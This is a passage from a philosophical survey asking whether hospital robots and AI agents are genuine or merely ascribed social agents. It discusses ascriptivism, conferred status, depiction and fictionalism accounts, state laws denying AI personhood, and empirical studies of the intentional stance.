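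Loui (1995) writes in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* that readers have uniformly found defeasibility the most agreeable part of Hart's essay. Loui also thinks Hart's claim that ascribing an act implies responsibility is less mistaken than some critics have supposed.

Somebody who believes in conferred statuses can accept everything Geach says about "if". A note is legal tender only because people have made it so. But in the sentence "If this note is legal tender, the shop must accept it", the words "legal tender" still describe the note, and they mean the same whether or not the speaker thinks it qualifies. "The robot promised" could similarly describe a standing that the robot's words have on the ward because the staff accept them as binding. The lawyer can then wonder whether the staff do accept them. Geach's objection works against a theory of what we are doing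 when we say that somebody promised, but a theory of conferred status is about what makes it true that somebody promised, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

### Pretending to promise

In her chapter for Hakli and Seibt's collection, Seibt uses a related idea to criticise Breazeal's description of a sociable robot as one that people treat "as if it were a person". She argues that "person" is a performative-ascriptive predicate, not a descriptive one. On her account, by calling an entity a person, a speaker undertakes certain commitments rather than listing the entity's features.

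Seibt's argument depends on how pretence works. When a child rides a stick and calls it a horse, only the child is acting, and Seibt calls this make-believe. In what she calls a fictional interaction, both sides behave in ways that resemble the real thing. For example, a NAO robot may return a person's greeting or start one itself. Both kinds of pretence require some resemblance. A greeting has features to copy, such as a raised hand or a friendly tone. But if "person" does not describe any features, nothing can resemble a person in the way that a stick resembles a horse.

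Seibt also says that commitments are "strictly bivalent", meaning that one has either undertaken a commitment or not. Someone who only pretends to undertake one has not undertaken it. An actor who promises on stage to repay a loan by Friday owes nobody any money. If Seibt is right, the hospital robot can't have made the nurse a make-believe promise with some of the force of a real one.

However, people can pretend to promise in more than one way. The actor and his audience both know that he isn't binding himself. A swindler who borrows money without meaning to repay it is also pretending, but the lender doesn't know this, and the swindler still owes the full amount. His case is consistent with bivalence, because he is fully committed, but it shows that a promise can bind somebody who never intended to keep it. An ascriptivist may hope to argue that a robot's promise can also bind it, even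 if, as critics object, no intention lay behind its words. The swindler is an imperfect precedent, though, because he intended the lender to take him as bound and understood what that meant.

In a sense, people can also treat something as if it had a status. A squatter can live in a house as if he owned it, mending the roof and changing the locks, although ownership is a status he does not have. The nurse can likewise plan her afternoon as if the robot had promised. Seibt could reply that the squatter copies an owner's behaviour without gaining any part of the ownership. This seems right, but it means her argument rules out pretend commitments and still allows people to act out the conduct that goes with real ones.

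She also holds that if we treat something as a person, the norms of our language commit us to counting it as one. This is more doubtful. Neighbours who ask the squatter's permission to cross the garden may only be trying to avoid a row, without counting the squatter as its owner.

Geach's test also applies to "person". A lawyer who says "If the robot is a person, the hospital may not sell it" has not committed herself to anything about the robot, so "person" must have some meaning apart from the commitment. An example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Duarte d'Almeida quotes, suggests how the word could have such a meaning and still be used to make a commitment. Telling a man that his wife is unfaithful may insult him, but it is also saying something true or false. Similarly, someone who calls the robot a person could be both stating that it has a certain standing and committing herself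 to treating it in certain ways. Seibt could accept this and keep her point about commitments, but she would have to give up her claim that "person" describes nothing.

### Our reasons for asking

In *Artificial Systems*, the philosopher Fabio Tollon extends ascriptivism from promises and persons to agency. He denies that agency is something "out there" in the world for us to discover. He calls it ascriptive because, when we ask whether something is an agent, we want to know whether it is responsible for its actions. He therefore suggests that we ask what reasons we have for caring whether artificial systems are agents, and how they ought to fit into our lives, instead of looking for metaphysical criteria. He also suggests that we consider the institutions around a system, not only its hardware.

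This is a fair picture of how the question comes up in a hospital, where an engineer scheduling repairs, a nurse planning her afternoon and an insurer deciding whom to bill have different reasons for asking whether the robot is an agent. But those reasons can conflict, and some of them are bad. If the robot knocks over a patient, the insurer may have a strong financial reason for wanting the robot, and not the hospital, to be the responsible agent, but that gives nobody else a reason to believe that it is.

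Tollon therefore needs to say which reasons count. The most plausible candidates are that the robot could explain itself, or would behave better after a reproach. But whether these reasons apply depends on what the robot can do, so the facts that realists care about become reasons for or against the ascription. A second problem is that we normally ask who did something before we decide whether to hold them responsible, as even the vengeful brother in Geach's story could have done. If being an agent just consisted in being responsible, we couldn't justify holding the robot responsible by pointing out that it was the agent.

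### How a ward could make a robot a social agent

Searle shared Geach's criticism of attempts to explain what words mean by what people do in saying them. Yet he is also the main theorist of conferred statuses, and his usual formula for them is "X counts as Y in context C". An individual can still be wrong about such a status. For example, a tourist might mistake a twenty-dollar bill for an advertisement. Searle thinks the point of having such statuses is the rights and duties they bring.

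The formula can apply to the robot itself as well as to its sentence about three o'clock. X is then the robot, Y is a participant in the ward's work who can give and receive undertakings, and C is the ward on an ordinary shift. The staff would have to show by their actions that they accepted this status. If the ward manager only announced that the robot was now a colleague, they might soon go back to treating it as a trolley. Staff who accepted the status would enter the robot's announcements in the same diary as the porters'. A nurse who told the robot that the samples would be ready and then forgot them would sincerely apologise to it. If the robot failed to turn up, the staff would ask it for an explanation before they called an engineer, and would judge the explanation as they would judge a porter's. On Searle's account, a new nurse who said after some months of this that the robot couldn't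 promise anything would be wrong about that ward, whatever she thought about robots in general.

A robot may become a social agent because people confer that status on it, but not every social agent can have become one this way. The staff can confer the status only because they already have the abilities of social agents: they can accept a proposal, notice when somebody has gone back on it and hold each other to it. If an earlier group had conferred these abilities on the staff, that group would have needed them too. An ascriptivist might answer that people confer the status on each other all at once, as the founders of a club admit each other as members. But the founders could make agreements before there was a club. So at least some social agents must have basic abilities that nobody conferred on them, and the realist is right about those agents even if the ascriptivist is right about the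 robot.

### A bearer that cannot know or honour its status

A banknote can be money, and a listed building can be protected from demolition, without understanding anything, because all the duties that go with these statuses belong to other people. A baby can own a house or be king of a country, as long as a guardian or regent makes the decisions. But a referee who can't see the pitch, like the treasurer who cannot add, really holds the post and still can't give the players what they wanted a referee for.

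Making a promise resembles refereeing more than it resembles being money. Promises are useful mainly because people can rely on them, so something has to make the promised act more likely. Suppose a recorded voice in a hospital lift says "I will be with you shortly". The staff could agree to count this as a promise, and could even complain to the lift, but neither would make it come any sooner, and they would probably soon complain to the maintenance department instead.

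The delivery robot could do better than the lift if giving its word changed its plans. The nurse would then get much of what she gets from a porter's promise, even if the robot didn't know that the staff regarded it as bound. But a porter can also handle less routine cases. If he sees an emergency, he can ask the nurse to release him from his promise, or judge that she would if he asked. A robot that doesn't know it is under an obligation could do this only if its engineers had thought to give it a routine for doing so. Realists themselves disagree about how much a promisor must understand about its obligation for its promise to count as one. The ascriptivist can leave that question open, but she has to admit that the less the robot understands, the less the ward gains by treating it as bound.

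Someone else can also make up for the robot's failures. If the hospital sends a porter whenever the robot can't come, the nurse can rely on the announcement even though the robot understands nothing. But then it is more natural to say that the hospital made the promise and the robot delivered the message, just as a railway company sells tickets through a machine.

### Companies, lakes and AI systems

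The law offers a test of these ideas because it already treats companies as legal persons that can own property, sue and be sued. Philosophers disagree about whether companies really believe or intend anything, but a court can order a company to pay its suppliers without settling that question.

Companies show that a bearer can hold the status without a mind of its own, but not that the status would work without any minds at all. Directors read the contracts that bind the company, employees carry them out, and damages come out of the company's money if they don't. A legislature could give a robot similar support by creating a fund in its name and appointing a trustee to manage it. The robot could then have contracts that courts would enforce. But those contracts would depend mostly on the trustee and the fund, and the legislature could set up the same arrangement for the lift.

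Several American states have recently ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho passed the country's first such law in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and also denied personhood to nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. As introduced, Utah Legislature's *H.B. 249* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land and atmospheric gases, among other things. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, dates the enactment to 1 May 2024.

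The movement has grown since then. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that at least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's bill was among those still pending in June.

Utah's list makes sense only if legal personhood is a status that governments can confer, unlike a physical property such as a boiling point. Legislators would not need to mention lakes if lacking a mind were enough to prevent something from becoming a legal person.

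Ohio's bill, listed on the Ohio Legislature's website as *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, combines this kind of rule with a factual claim. Enacting the bill would make it true that AI systems are not legal persons in Ohio. It couldn't make them nonsentient, because whether a system feels anything doesn't depend on a vote. If some system did feel pain, the personhood rule would still be fully effective, but the declaration about sentience would be false. At most, the declaration could require courts to proceed as if the system felt nothing. A commentary in News From The States objects that the bill would rule on a question of metaphysics, and notes that this goes further than Utah's law.

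The Regulatory Review calls laws of this sort premature and too categorical. It also says they close the question of AI personhood permanently, which is probably too strong, since later legislatures can usually repeal them. If Utah repealed its law and recognised AI systems as legal persons, their status would change immediately without any change to the machines.

The legislators often defend these laws by pointing to what AI systems are. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, the sponsor of the Oklahoma bill says that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer. But companies are also man-made, and they have many rights that hammers lack. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of the Ohio bill, says that being able to speak would not make a donkey human. That is true, but companies aren't human either, and they are legal persons. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential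 People*, the legislative history in Idaho and Utah suggests that lawmakers there wanted to reserve legal personhood for humans. If they applied that principle consistently, they would have to deny legal personhood to companies too.

Claggett's practical reason is better. As Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) explains, he wants to hold people and businesses accountable for what they do with AI, and to stop them from using "the AI did it" as a defence. This defence depends on the ambiguity that Hart and Geach argued about. "The AI did it" may be a correct account of what caused some harm, and a court can accept it as such. Claggett wants to prevent the further step of ascribing responsibility to the AI so that its user escapes it. Granting personhood to AI systems could make that step easier. Companies can also shield the people behind them, so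 this is a reason for caution about conferring personhood on anything, and it doesn't show that machines are specially incapable of being persons.

None of this decides what the robot's words count as on a ward. AGORA classes Utah's law as applying mainly to government, not the private sector, and a private hospital's staff can still treat the robot's announcements as binding among themselves. A child can break a promise to swap bicycles with another child even if no court would enforce it. The context C in Searle's formula can be a ward as well as a legal system. If the staff hold the robot to its word and it fails to return at three, an ascriptivist can say that it has broken a promise to the nurse, even though she can sue only the hospital.

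## Is there a position between real and merely ascribed social agency?

A nurse may thank a hospital robot, apologise to it when samples are late, and complain if it doesn't come back on time. She may also help a porter switch it off and load it into a van without wondering whether it minds. She isn't obviously confused, but she doesn't seem to believe either that the robot is a colleague or that it is only a trolley. Some writers think she is taking part in a pretence. Others think that social agency comes in degrees or in non-human kinds, and that the robot really has some of it.

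### Robots as depictions

People talk to robots and show them things, even though they know that robots are machines. Clark and Fischer (2023) call this the "social artifact puzzle" in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy or a hand puppet.

On this account a depiction involves three scenes, which Clark and Fischer illustrate with Michelangelo's *David*. The base scene is a piece of Carrara marble more than five metres tall. The depiction proper consists of the features of the marble that show a muscular man, along with anything that helps viewers interpret them, such as a sign with David's name. The scene depicted is the one viewers imagine, in which David prepares to fight Goliath. A visitor can point at the statue and refer to any of the three scenes by saying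 "That is marble", "That is a statue by Michelangelo" or "That is David". The scenes also correspond part by part. For example, one lump of the marble is a sculpted hand, which represents David's hand.

The hospital robot's base scene would be its motors, battery and loudspeaker. The depiction would include its voice and the way it turns towards the nurse, but not the scratches on its side. The character it depicts might be a polite porter who says he will be back at three.

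People watching a film imagine themselves transported into its world, but with a puppet or a robot they imagine the character brought into the room with them. Clark and Fischer describe a man called Ben kicking a ball back and forth with Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot. In one layer, a machine moves a foot-shaped part and the ball rolls towards Ben, while in the other, a character called Asimo kicks him the ball. Ben engages with the character while understanding that a machine depicts it, just as an audience feels horror when Hamlet stabs Polonius but doesn't call an ambulance. The comparison with theatre is imperfect, because nobody on stage dies, whereas the ball really moves. Clark and Fischer accept this, and say that a character imported into our surroundings can do real things with real objects.

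Clark and Fischer distinguish two classes of agent besides the character: recipients, who watch the robot or interact with it, and authorities, the designers, makers and owners responsible for it. They compare most social robots to a bakery assistant, who acts on the bakery's authority. If she insults a customer, he will blame her but hold the bakery legally responsible. Likewise, the nurse could be annoyed with the courteous porter but complain to the hospital.

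Clark and Fischer test the account on a short scene with Smooth, a robot that carries drinks on its back and has no arms. Smooth offered water, in English, to three Danish adults, whom they call Arne, Beth and Carl. Beth took a glass, and when Smooth said "Cheers!", she raised it and said the same. She then spoke to her friends in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. Arne and Carl never answered the robot.

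The scene raises three questions: why Beth was willing to interact with Smooth when her friends were not, why she switched abruptly from treating it as a guest to treating it as an object, and how she could accept a toast from something that couldn't lift a glass. None of this is very strange if Smooth is a depiction. People can understand a pretence and decline to join in, they can drop it whenever they like, and they know that some features of a prop aren't part of it, such as the seam down a doll's back.

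According to an older theory, the media equation, people respond socially to computers and robots automatically and without being aware of it. Clark and Fischer object that responses vary too much to be automatic. In one study, 97 per cent of young participants returned a robot's greeting and shook its hand. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 per cent of the people greeted by the robot Smooth replied. When a robotic wheelchair greeted people in a laboratory, only 40 per cent did. The robots and settings differed, so these figures don't measure people's willingness to pretend, but they count against a purely automatic response.

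The account also explains odd answers to questionnaires. In the study with the 97 per cent figure, most participants said that the robot, Robovie, had feelings, and most also said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer point out that "Robovie" can name the machine, the prop or the character, so a participant may have been thinking of the character when asked about feelings and the machine when asked about selling it.

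Most of this is a theory of attribution, which a realist can accept in full. Clark and Fischer are themselves realists about the machine, whose properties don't depend on what people imagine. Their account is ascriptivist about the character. The porter is courteous because the hospital robot's makers meant people to imagine him that way and people recognise that intention, not because of anything inside the robot. A nurse who privately decides that the porter is a spy has misunderstood him, just as a visitor who takes the *David* for an apple picker has misunderstood the statue.

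### Is Beth pretending?

Clark and Fischer's article appeared with commentaries by other researchers, many of whom denied that people are pretending. Friedman and Tasimi (2023), in *The second-order problem of other minds*, ask how anyone could tell whether people are pretending. Philosophers have long discussed how we know that other people have minds, and Friedman and Tasimi add the problem of how we know whether other people think they are dealing with a mind or with a depiction of one.

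With most depictions, people hold back in ways that show they know the thing isn't real. Children who pretend to eat plastic fruit don't bite it. People hold back with robots too, but Friedman and Tasimi suggest that this may be because they take robots for genuine agents with limited abilities and limited moral standing. People's willingness to sell Robovie doesn't show that they think of it as a puppet, because they also buy and sell dogs, and hold owners liable for the harm their dogs do. Slave-owning societies treated human beings in the same way, and they are unlikely to have regarded the people they enslaved as depictions. Arne's and Carl's silence is ambiguous as well, because some people speak to their dogs only in commands.

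They add that concern for a robot might be easier to interpret than a lack of concern. If people worry about a robot's welfare for its own sake, and not because it is expensive or because cruelty is a bad habit, this suggests that they take it for a real agent. If they don't worry, they may see it as either a depiction or an agent of little importance. Even concern is ambiguous, though, because people also worry about characters in films. One would have to check whether the concern outlasts the encounter, for instance whether a nurse who felt sorry for the robot on Friday calls the workshop on Monday to ask about it.

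Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, compare robots with the actors in a haunted house. Visitors know before and after the tour that the werewolves aren't real, but this knowledge has little effect while one is chasing them down a dark corridor. Eng, Chi and Gray also cite an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat that begged them not to. Participants apologised to it and explained that they had no choice.

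Clark and Fischer can explain both cases, because they think a pretence can produce real emotions. Students, for example, cry at sad films about people who never existed. The haunted house even gives their view some support, since visitors scream at the werewolf but don't try to kill it.

Förster, Broz and Neerincx (2023), in *Taking a strong interactional stance*, describe a more awkward case. A man was teaching the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike robot. At first he talked to it as if to a toddler, but then he decided that single words would suit its learning algorithm better, and he kept to them over several sessions. When Deechee started to say "done" at the wrong moments, he lapsed and explained to it that he was the one who said "well done". By then he had apparently stopped pretending and was treating Deechee as a machine to be trained. Förster and colleagues infer that automatic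 processes briefly overrode his decision. Clark and Fischer do allow that some of the processes involved are automatic, but this man seems to have been drawn back into the pretence against his own policy, whereas people usually choose to join a game.

Orgs and Cross (2023) make the boldest objection in *Dancing robots*. They argue that in the interaction between Beth and Smooth, one physical agent offered a glass of water to another, who took it and drank, and that none of this was a depiction. They compare Smooth to a performance artist rather than an actor. In *The Artist Is Present*, Marina Abramović sat at a table in a gallery and really met the visitors who sat down opposite her, without playing a character. Orgs and Cross conclude that Smooth is a genuine social agent. They also point out that we can regard people on several levels, as a surgeon does when she attends to a patient's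 tissues and leaves his personality aside, so being able to regard robots this way doesn't make them depictions.

Orgs and Cross are right that the glass of water was real. But a vending machine also dispenses real drinks, and few people would call it a social agent. If the difference is that Smooth speaks and turns to face people, Orgs and Cross need to explain why those features make the exchange social rather than just make it look social. Abramović's visitors knew that they could bore or move her.

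Malle and Zhao, in another commentary, distinguish what robots are from how people understand them, two questions that the others tend to conflate. They agree with Clark and Fischer that most present robots only depict social agents, but they think that people often fail to treat them as depictions and credit them with more autonomy than they have. They expect future robots to be agents in their own right. A realist can therefore accept the depiction account of what most present robots are while rejecting its account of how people understand them.

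### "Real" and "realistic"

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that their critics have misunderstood the word "real". They propose two tests. If something is a real X, we can say it is actually or literally an X, and we can't call it a realistic X. A toy dog may be realistic, but it would be odd to call an actual dog realistic. They conclude that the robot Nao isn't a real social agent, since we can call it a realistic one. Clark and Fischer take a genuine social agent to be a living being that can interact socially with humans. They add that Eng and colleagues, by saying people see robots "as" real social agents, imply that robots are not.

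This last point is wrong, because patients see the consultant as a doctor and she is one. The tests are also less decisive than they look, because they show how English speakers classify things now. An artificial flower isn't a flower, but artificial light is light. We need to know what agency is to tell which of these an artificial agent resembles, and Clark and Fischer settle this by making life part of the definition. Bickhard also thinks that genuine sociality requires something close to being alive, but he argues for it.

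Clark and Fischer's reply to another objection is stronger. Petersen and Almor (2023), in *Anthropomorphism, not depiction, explains interaction with social robots*, observe that drivers plead with cars that won't start, although a car depicts nobody. They conclude that depiction isn't needed to explain why people talk to robots either. Clark and Fischer answer that the driver acts alone. He may imagine the car as stubborn or tired, and nothing makes either correct. Beth and Smooth, however, coordinated: Smooth made an offer and Beth accepted it, and Smooth proposed a toast and Beth returned it.

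Clark and Fischer use the same distinction to separate their view from Dennett's. They think the intentional stance suits the character and the design stance suits the physical robot. But an observer can adopt a stance without anyone else's cooperation, whereas a user has to attribute the states that the makers intended her to attribute. The two approaches can therefore lead to different conclusions. Suppose the makers of the hospital robot wanted a sociable porter, but its behavior is best explained by a desire to end every conversation as soon as possible. An interpretivist would say the robot has that desire, while Clark and Fischer would say the character is still a sociable porter, whom the machine depicts badly.

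Their objection to the phrase "mere depiction", which several critics used, is also fair. Nobody would call *King Lear* a mere depiction, because the audience cares about the story. But this objection defends the value of depictions, while the critics were asking whether Beth's partner existed outside the depiction.

### AI agents as fictional individuals

In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025), Fisher extends the idea of pretence to AI agents, meaning AI systems that can carry out tasks independently and have some authority to do so. He borrows a device from metaphysics, where a philosopher who doubts that there are other possible worlds can still use them in her theories if she adds "according to the fiction" to her claims about them. Fisher adds the same words to statements about AI agents. He says that there are no AI agents in reality, but that according to the fiction there are,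 and they make decisions and answer for them.

The developers are the storytellers. They give the agent a persona, goals and limits, and users sometimes add to the story through their prompts. One of Fisher's examples is Aushen Ride, a character on the website Character.ai who is a motorbike enthusiast and gives maintenance advice. Much of the advice is true, which is unusual for fiction, and Fisher compares such systems to historical novels and dramatised documentaries that are meant to tell the truth about a period.

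Clark and Fischer describe people's mental processes, whereas Fisher's thesis is about what statements mean and what we ought to do with them. His view could still be right if psychologists found that most users sincerely believe in the agents they talk to, but those users would then be saying something untrue. His theory also recommends a pretence as well as describing one. He thinks developers and deployers have reason to make the fiction explicit, since users who take an agent for real may become emotionally attached to it.

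Fisher's fictionalism has difficulty accounting for what AI agents do. Spider-Man saves New York only in the story, but an AI agent asked to cancel a hotel booking may really cancel it. Fisher acknowledges that the system's commands have effects. The comparison with historical novels doesn't help, because a novel about Waterloo describes a battle that happened anyway, while the booking disappears because of what the system did. Fisher could coherently say that the cancellation is real and only the "agent" who decided on it is fictional. But that would no longer be a general truth about AI talk, because it depends on whether anything in the system amounts to a decision. Permissive realists about belief and intention think that something in a system of this kind might.

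Fisher wants the fiction mainly for its practical use. He calls it a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm and nobody can properly be held to account. He suggests that a fiction in which the agent is responsible could fill some of these gaps, and that in other cases the fiction could explicitly make the developer or user responsible instead. But a patient injured by a robot can't collect damages from a fictional agent. The fiction helps her only if real people follow a rule based on it, such as that the hospital pays whenever the robot is responsible in the fiction. With such a rule, the robot's liability looks much like a conferred status, and we no longer need to call it fictional.

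Fisher is a realist about moral agency. He rejects the view that good enough behaviour makes a system a moral agent because AI systems don't act for the right reasons or with the right feelings, which is a claim about the systems themselves. Inside the fiction, everything depends on what the storytellers stipulate. He therefore applies realism to actual moral agency and ascriptivism to the fiction, and no robot capacity falls under both.

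### Six ways to take part in a greeting

Pretence accounts are least convincing where the machine does what it is said to depict. Clark and Fischer describe a woman who told a robot concierge that she needed to powder her nose. It asked her to rephrase, she asked where the bathroom was, and it directed her to aisle 13. They use the exchange to argue that a social robot must depict the ways people keep a conversation on track. But the machine failed to process her first remark, registered the failure and asked again. She found the bathroom because of this, and no part of the repair seems to have been make-believe.

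Seibt (2023), in *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing*, allows for such cases. She accepts that people experience some robot actions as depictions, but thinks that others are social actions in their own right. She also rejects the comparison with fictional characters, arguing that a social interaction can't be half actual and half fictional. For example, a rescue robot can order people out of a burning building on behalf of the fire service, but not as a fictional character such as Hamlet.

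Her earlier chapter in the collection that she edited with Hakli provides a finer vocabulary for this. It lists five ways in which one process can simulate another. From the closest to the loosest, they are replicating, imitating, mimicking, displaying and approximating. Seibt defines them formally, through relations between the processes that two systems carry out. An example gives a rough idea of the differences. Suppose the process is recognising a colleague:

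- A robot replicates it if its own process works in the same way as a person's throughout, and only the material is different.
- It imitates recognition if it shares some of the inner steps, such as comparing a face with remembered faces.
- It mimics recognition if only the outward course of events is similar. The robot turns and says the right name, but it got the name from a chip in her badge.
- It displays recognition if it merely produces a typical sign of it, such as eyes that light up whenever anybody approaches.
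- It approximates recognition if even the sign is only somewhat like the original, as a single rising beep might be.

A system can also carry out the process in full, which Seibt calls realising it. That makes six possibilities for each process that an interaction requires.

In a simplified greeting, each party has to do two things: notice the other and give a sign of welcome. There are six ways to do each, so each party can take part in 6 × 6 = 36 ways. Any of one party's ways can combine with any of the other's, so there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 kinds of greeting. If the nurse both notices and welcomes the robot in the full sense, 36 kinds remain, one for each way the robot might take part.

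If each party's share consists of n processes, there are 6ⁿ ways to carry it out. A table of them has 6ⁿ rows, one for each combination, and n columns, one for each process. Seibt's full scheme pairs two such tables, which gives (6ⁿ × n) × (6ⁿ × n). The abstract that circulates online misprints 6ⁿ as 6n, which would allow only 12 combinations for the two processes in our greeting instead of 36. If a greeting also required each party to wait for a response, each would have 216 ways to carry out its share, and there would be 46,656 kinds of greeting.

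Few of these will ever matter, but the scheme lets us be more exact than saying that the robot "sort of" greets people. A robot that says "Good morning" whenever its motion sensor is triggered may give a good sign while barely approximating the noticing. If its engineers add a camera and a memory of whom it has already met today, it approximates the noticing better, with no change to the sign. The scheme also applies between people. A receptionist who says "Good morning" without looking up from his screen gives the sign without most of the noticing.

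Realism fits the question of which of the six modes a robot achieves, because the answer depends on how the robot's processes compare with the original ones. The choice of processes to compare depends more on us, since our practices determine what a greeting involves. A community that required a greeting to express goodwill, for example, would need a third column. The scheme also doesn't set a limit on how poor a simulation can be and still count as a greeting, and people might reasonably set different limits for a receptionist and a robot.

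Seibt also reports that critics of social robotics worry that our standards for social interaction will change. At present we can criticise somebody for only going through the motions of a greeting. If people grow used to partners who can do nothing else, they may come to think that a greeting consists only of those motions, and the criticism will lose its point. An ascriptivist has more reason to fear this change than a realist about feelings, who can say that an empty greeting would still be empty after everyone had stopped noticing.

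### Sociomorphing

Psychologists say that people anthropomorphise a thing when they see human traits in it that it lacks. Seibt introduced the word "sociomorphing" for perceiving social capacities that a non-human thing actually has, even if they are unlike ours. A shepherd who sees that her dog is waiting for a signal isn't anthropomorphising it, because dogs can wait for signals.

In her commentary, Seibt distinguishes ten levels of social coordination, ranging from biological automatisms to empathy and acting together as a "we". She thinks robots realise some of the lower levels, such as keeping an appropriate distance when they move around people, but can at present only simulate higher ones, such as understanding social norms. On this view, the hospital robot's detour is real social coordination at a lower level, because the robot is sharing a corridor with two other bodies, but at a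 higher level it only simulates respect for a norm against walking between people in conversation. The sentence about three o'clock is harder to place, because Seibt argues that nobody can partly make a commitment.

Depiction then becomes one phase in how people make sense of a robot, and it is most prominent when the simulation is poor. Kismet's smile takes some effort to read, so people consciously understand it as a picture of a smile. Newer robots such as Ameca and Sophia have much more lifelike faces, and Seibt suggests that we may experience their smiles as insincere rather than as depicted. Asimo's ceremonial bow may be a depiction, but when it points to the right, it is actually pointing.

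The pointing example is convincing, because a visitor who follows Asimo's arm will find the door. The smiling example is less convincing. A person who smiles insincerely hides what she feels, or that she feels nothing in particular, and she could have smiled sincerely. If Sophia has no feelings, its smile is neither sincere nor insincere, and anyone who experiences it as insincere is anthropomorphising after all.

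A larger difficulty is knowing which of the two is going on. Seibt appeals to research in which robots' movements trigger many of the same unconscious perceptual mechanisms as people's movements. But as Orgs and Cross mention, moving shapes on a screen also give viewers a vivid impression of agency and social relationships, even though the shapes don't coordinate with anybody. Seibt's own explanation makes the problem worse. She suggests that it is safer to treat too many things as social than too few, because we can correct the first mistake harmlessly, while failing to recognise a social agent gives offence. If so, we should expect our perception to produce many false alarms.

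We therefore have to examine the robot to find out whether a capacity is actual. If the hospital robot widens its detour when one of the doctors steps back, and cuts it short when they leave, it is adjusting to them. If it swings out at the same spot in an empty corridor, the doctors only thought it was adjusting to them. The distinction between sociomorphing and anthropomorphising is realist because it depends on whether the robot has the capacity that people see in it. But Seibt's account of the interaction as a whole has an ascriptive element. She counts seven perspectives in any exchange between two parties, three for each party and one for an outside observer, and she holds that much of a person's sense-making begins with asking how the other party will understand what they are doing. Asking this shapes the encounter even when the other party understands nothing.

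### Joint action, degrees of agency and conversation

Several other philosophers look for a middle position by lowering the requirements. Strasser and Wilby argue that some of what people do with machines is more than using a tool, although no machine meets the conditions that philosophers usually set for joint action between people. They propose a minimal kind of joint action that a person and a machine can share. Suppose the nurse and the robot steer a heavy bed through a doorway together. The robot slows down when she does, she corrects the angle when it meets the frame, and neither could manage alone. An electric bed that rolled forward at a fixed speed would be a tool. The robot is more than that because it adjusts its part to hers, and whether it does so is a matter of fact. They also think that people need a new stance toward such machines, in addition to Dennett's intentional and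 design stances. If that stance is only a good way to deal with the machine, taking it doesn't change what the machine is. But if being a partner consists in the stance working well, their view is partly interpretivist.

Longin applies the idea of degrees to agency in general. On such an account, the hospital robot can be more of an agent than a thermostat and less of one than a porter, and we don't have to specify where agency begins. This part of the account is realist because the degree depends on the system's features. But a hospital often needs a yes or no, for example when it decides whether the robot can sign for a delivery of drugs. Its managers can't determine the threshold by measuring the degree of agency, so they have to set it by considering what the signature is for.

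Abumusab argues that the capacity for conversation is a social property, and that chatbots are social agents because they have it. The claim is attractive because conversation, unlike belief, happens between parties, so we can't treat it as something hidden inside one of them that may or may not really be there. If a chatbot follows what a user says, answers her questions, notices a misunderstanding and returns to an earlier point of hers, it is natural to say that they had a conversation, whatever else is true of the chatbot.

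A critic can reply that the user may have supplied both halves of the conversation. People have had long exchanges with very simple programs that turned their own remarks into questions. Abumusab needs the capacity to belong to the chatbot, which is a realist requirement, so the chatbot's own remarks must help sustain the conversation. One could test this by having the user say something confused and seeing whether the chatbot corrects her or goes along with the confusion. Whether an exchange of well-chosen remarks is a conversation when one party has nothing at stake in it depends more on what we count as a conversation, and the ascriptivist can help answer that question.

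In their reply to their critics, Clark and Fischer also treat communication as central. They say that a social robot must represent an agent who can coordinate with people, communicate with them, build up shared knowledge with a particular person and check that each has understood the other. When they wrote this, in 2023, few robots could do much of it. A system that did all four would be awkward for their account, because it would have the abilities that they say it only depicts. They could still deny that it was a genuine social agent on the grounds that it wasn't alive, but that reason would have nothing to do with what happened in the conversation.

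These views also rank machines differently. If social agency depends on conversation, a chatbot without a body is a better candidate than the delivery robot, which can say only a few sentences. If sharing space with people is already a social capacity, as Seibt believes, the delivery robot has a capacity that the chatbot lacks, and realises it on every trip down the corridor.

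## What do people ascribe to robots, and do they think it is real?

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of moving geometrical shapes. The viewers told long stories about the shapes and described their characters, as van der Woerdt and Haselager recount in *When robots appear to have a mind*. Probably none of them thought that a triangle had a mind. When a nurse says that the hospital robot wants to get past, and may also step aside for it, it is harder to tell whether she believes it has anything like a wish. Researchers have studied what people say about robots, what they do with them and what they believe about them, and the results often differ.

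### The words people choose

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced a questionnaire to measure how readily people explain a robot's behaviour by mental states. It showed photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot, grasping, pointing or looking at things in 34 short scenes. Each scene came with two explanations, one mental (such as curiosity) and one mechanical (such as calibration). Participants moved a slider from the middle towards the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

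The 106 Italian-speaking participants scored 40.73 on average, and averages for single scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 27 had an average above 50, and people in this group tended to push the slider towards one end or the other. Marchesi and colleagues also report that the overall average was significantly above zero, but because nobody can score below zero, this shows only that people did not always choose the mechanical extreme.

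Participants had to choose between ready-made explanations, so someone who would never have called a robot curious might still have preferred "curious" to a strange remark about calibration. The questionnaire also doesn't compare robots with humans, because mechanical explanations of a person's behaviour sound absurd. Marchesi and colleagues describe an earlier study that did compare the two, using pictures and descriptions of a person or a robot doing things like baking or burning a cake. People explained both agents' behaviour by mental causes to a similar extent, but were less confident about the robot.

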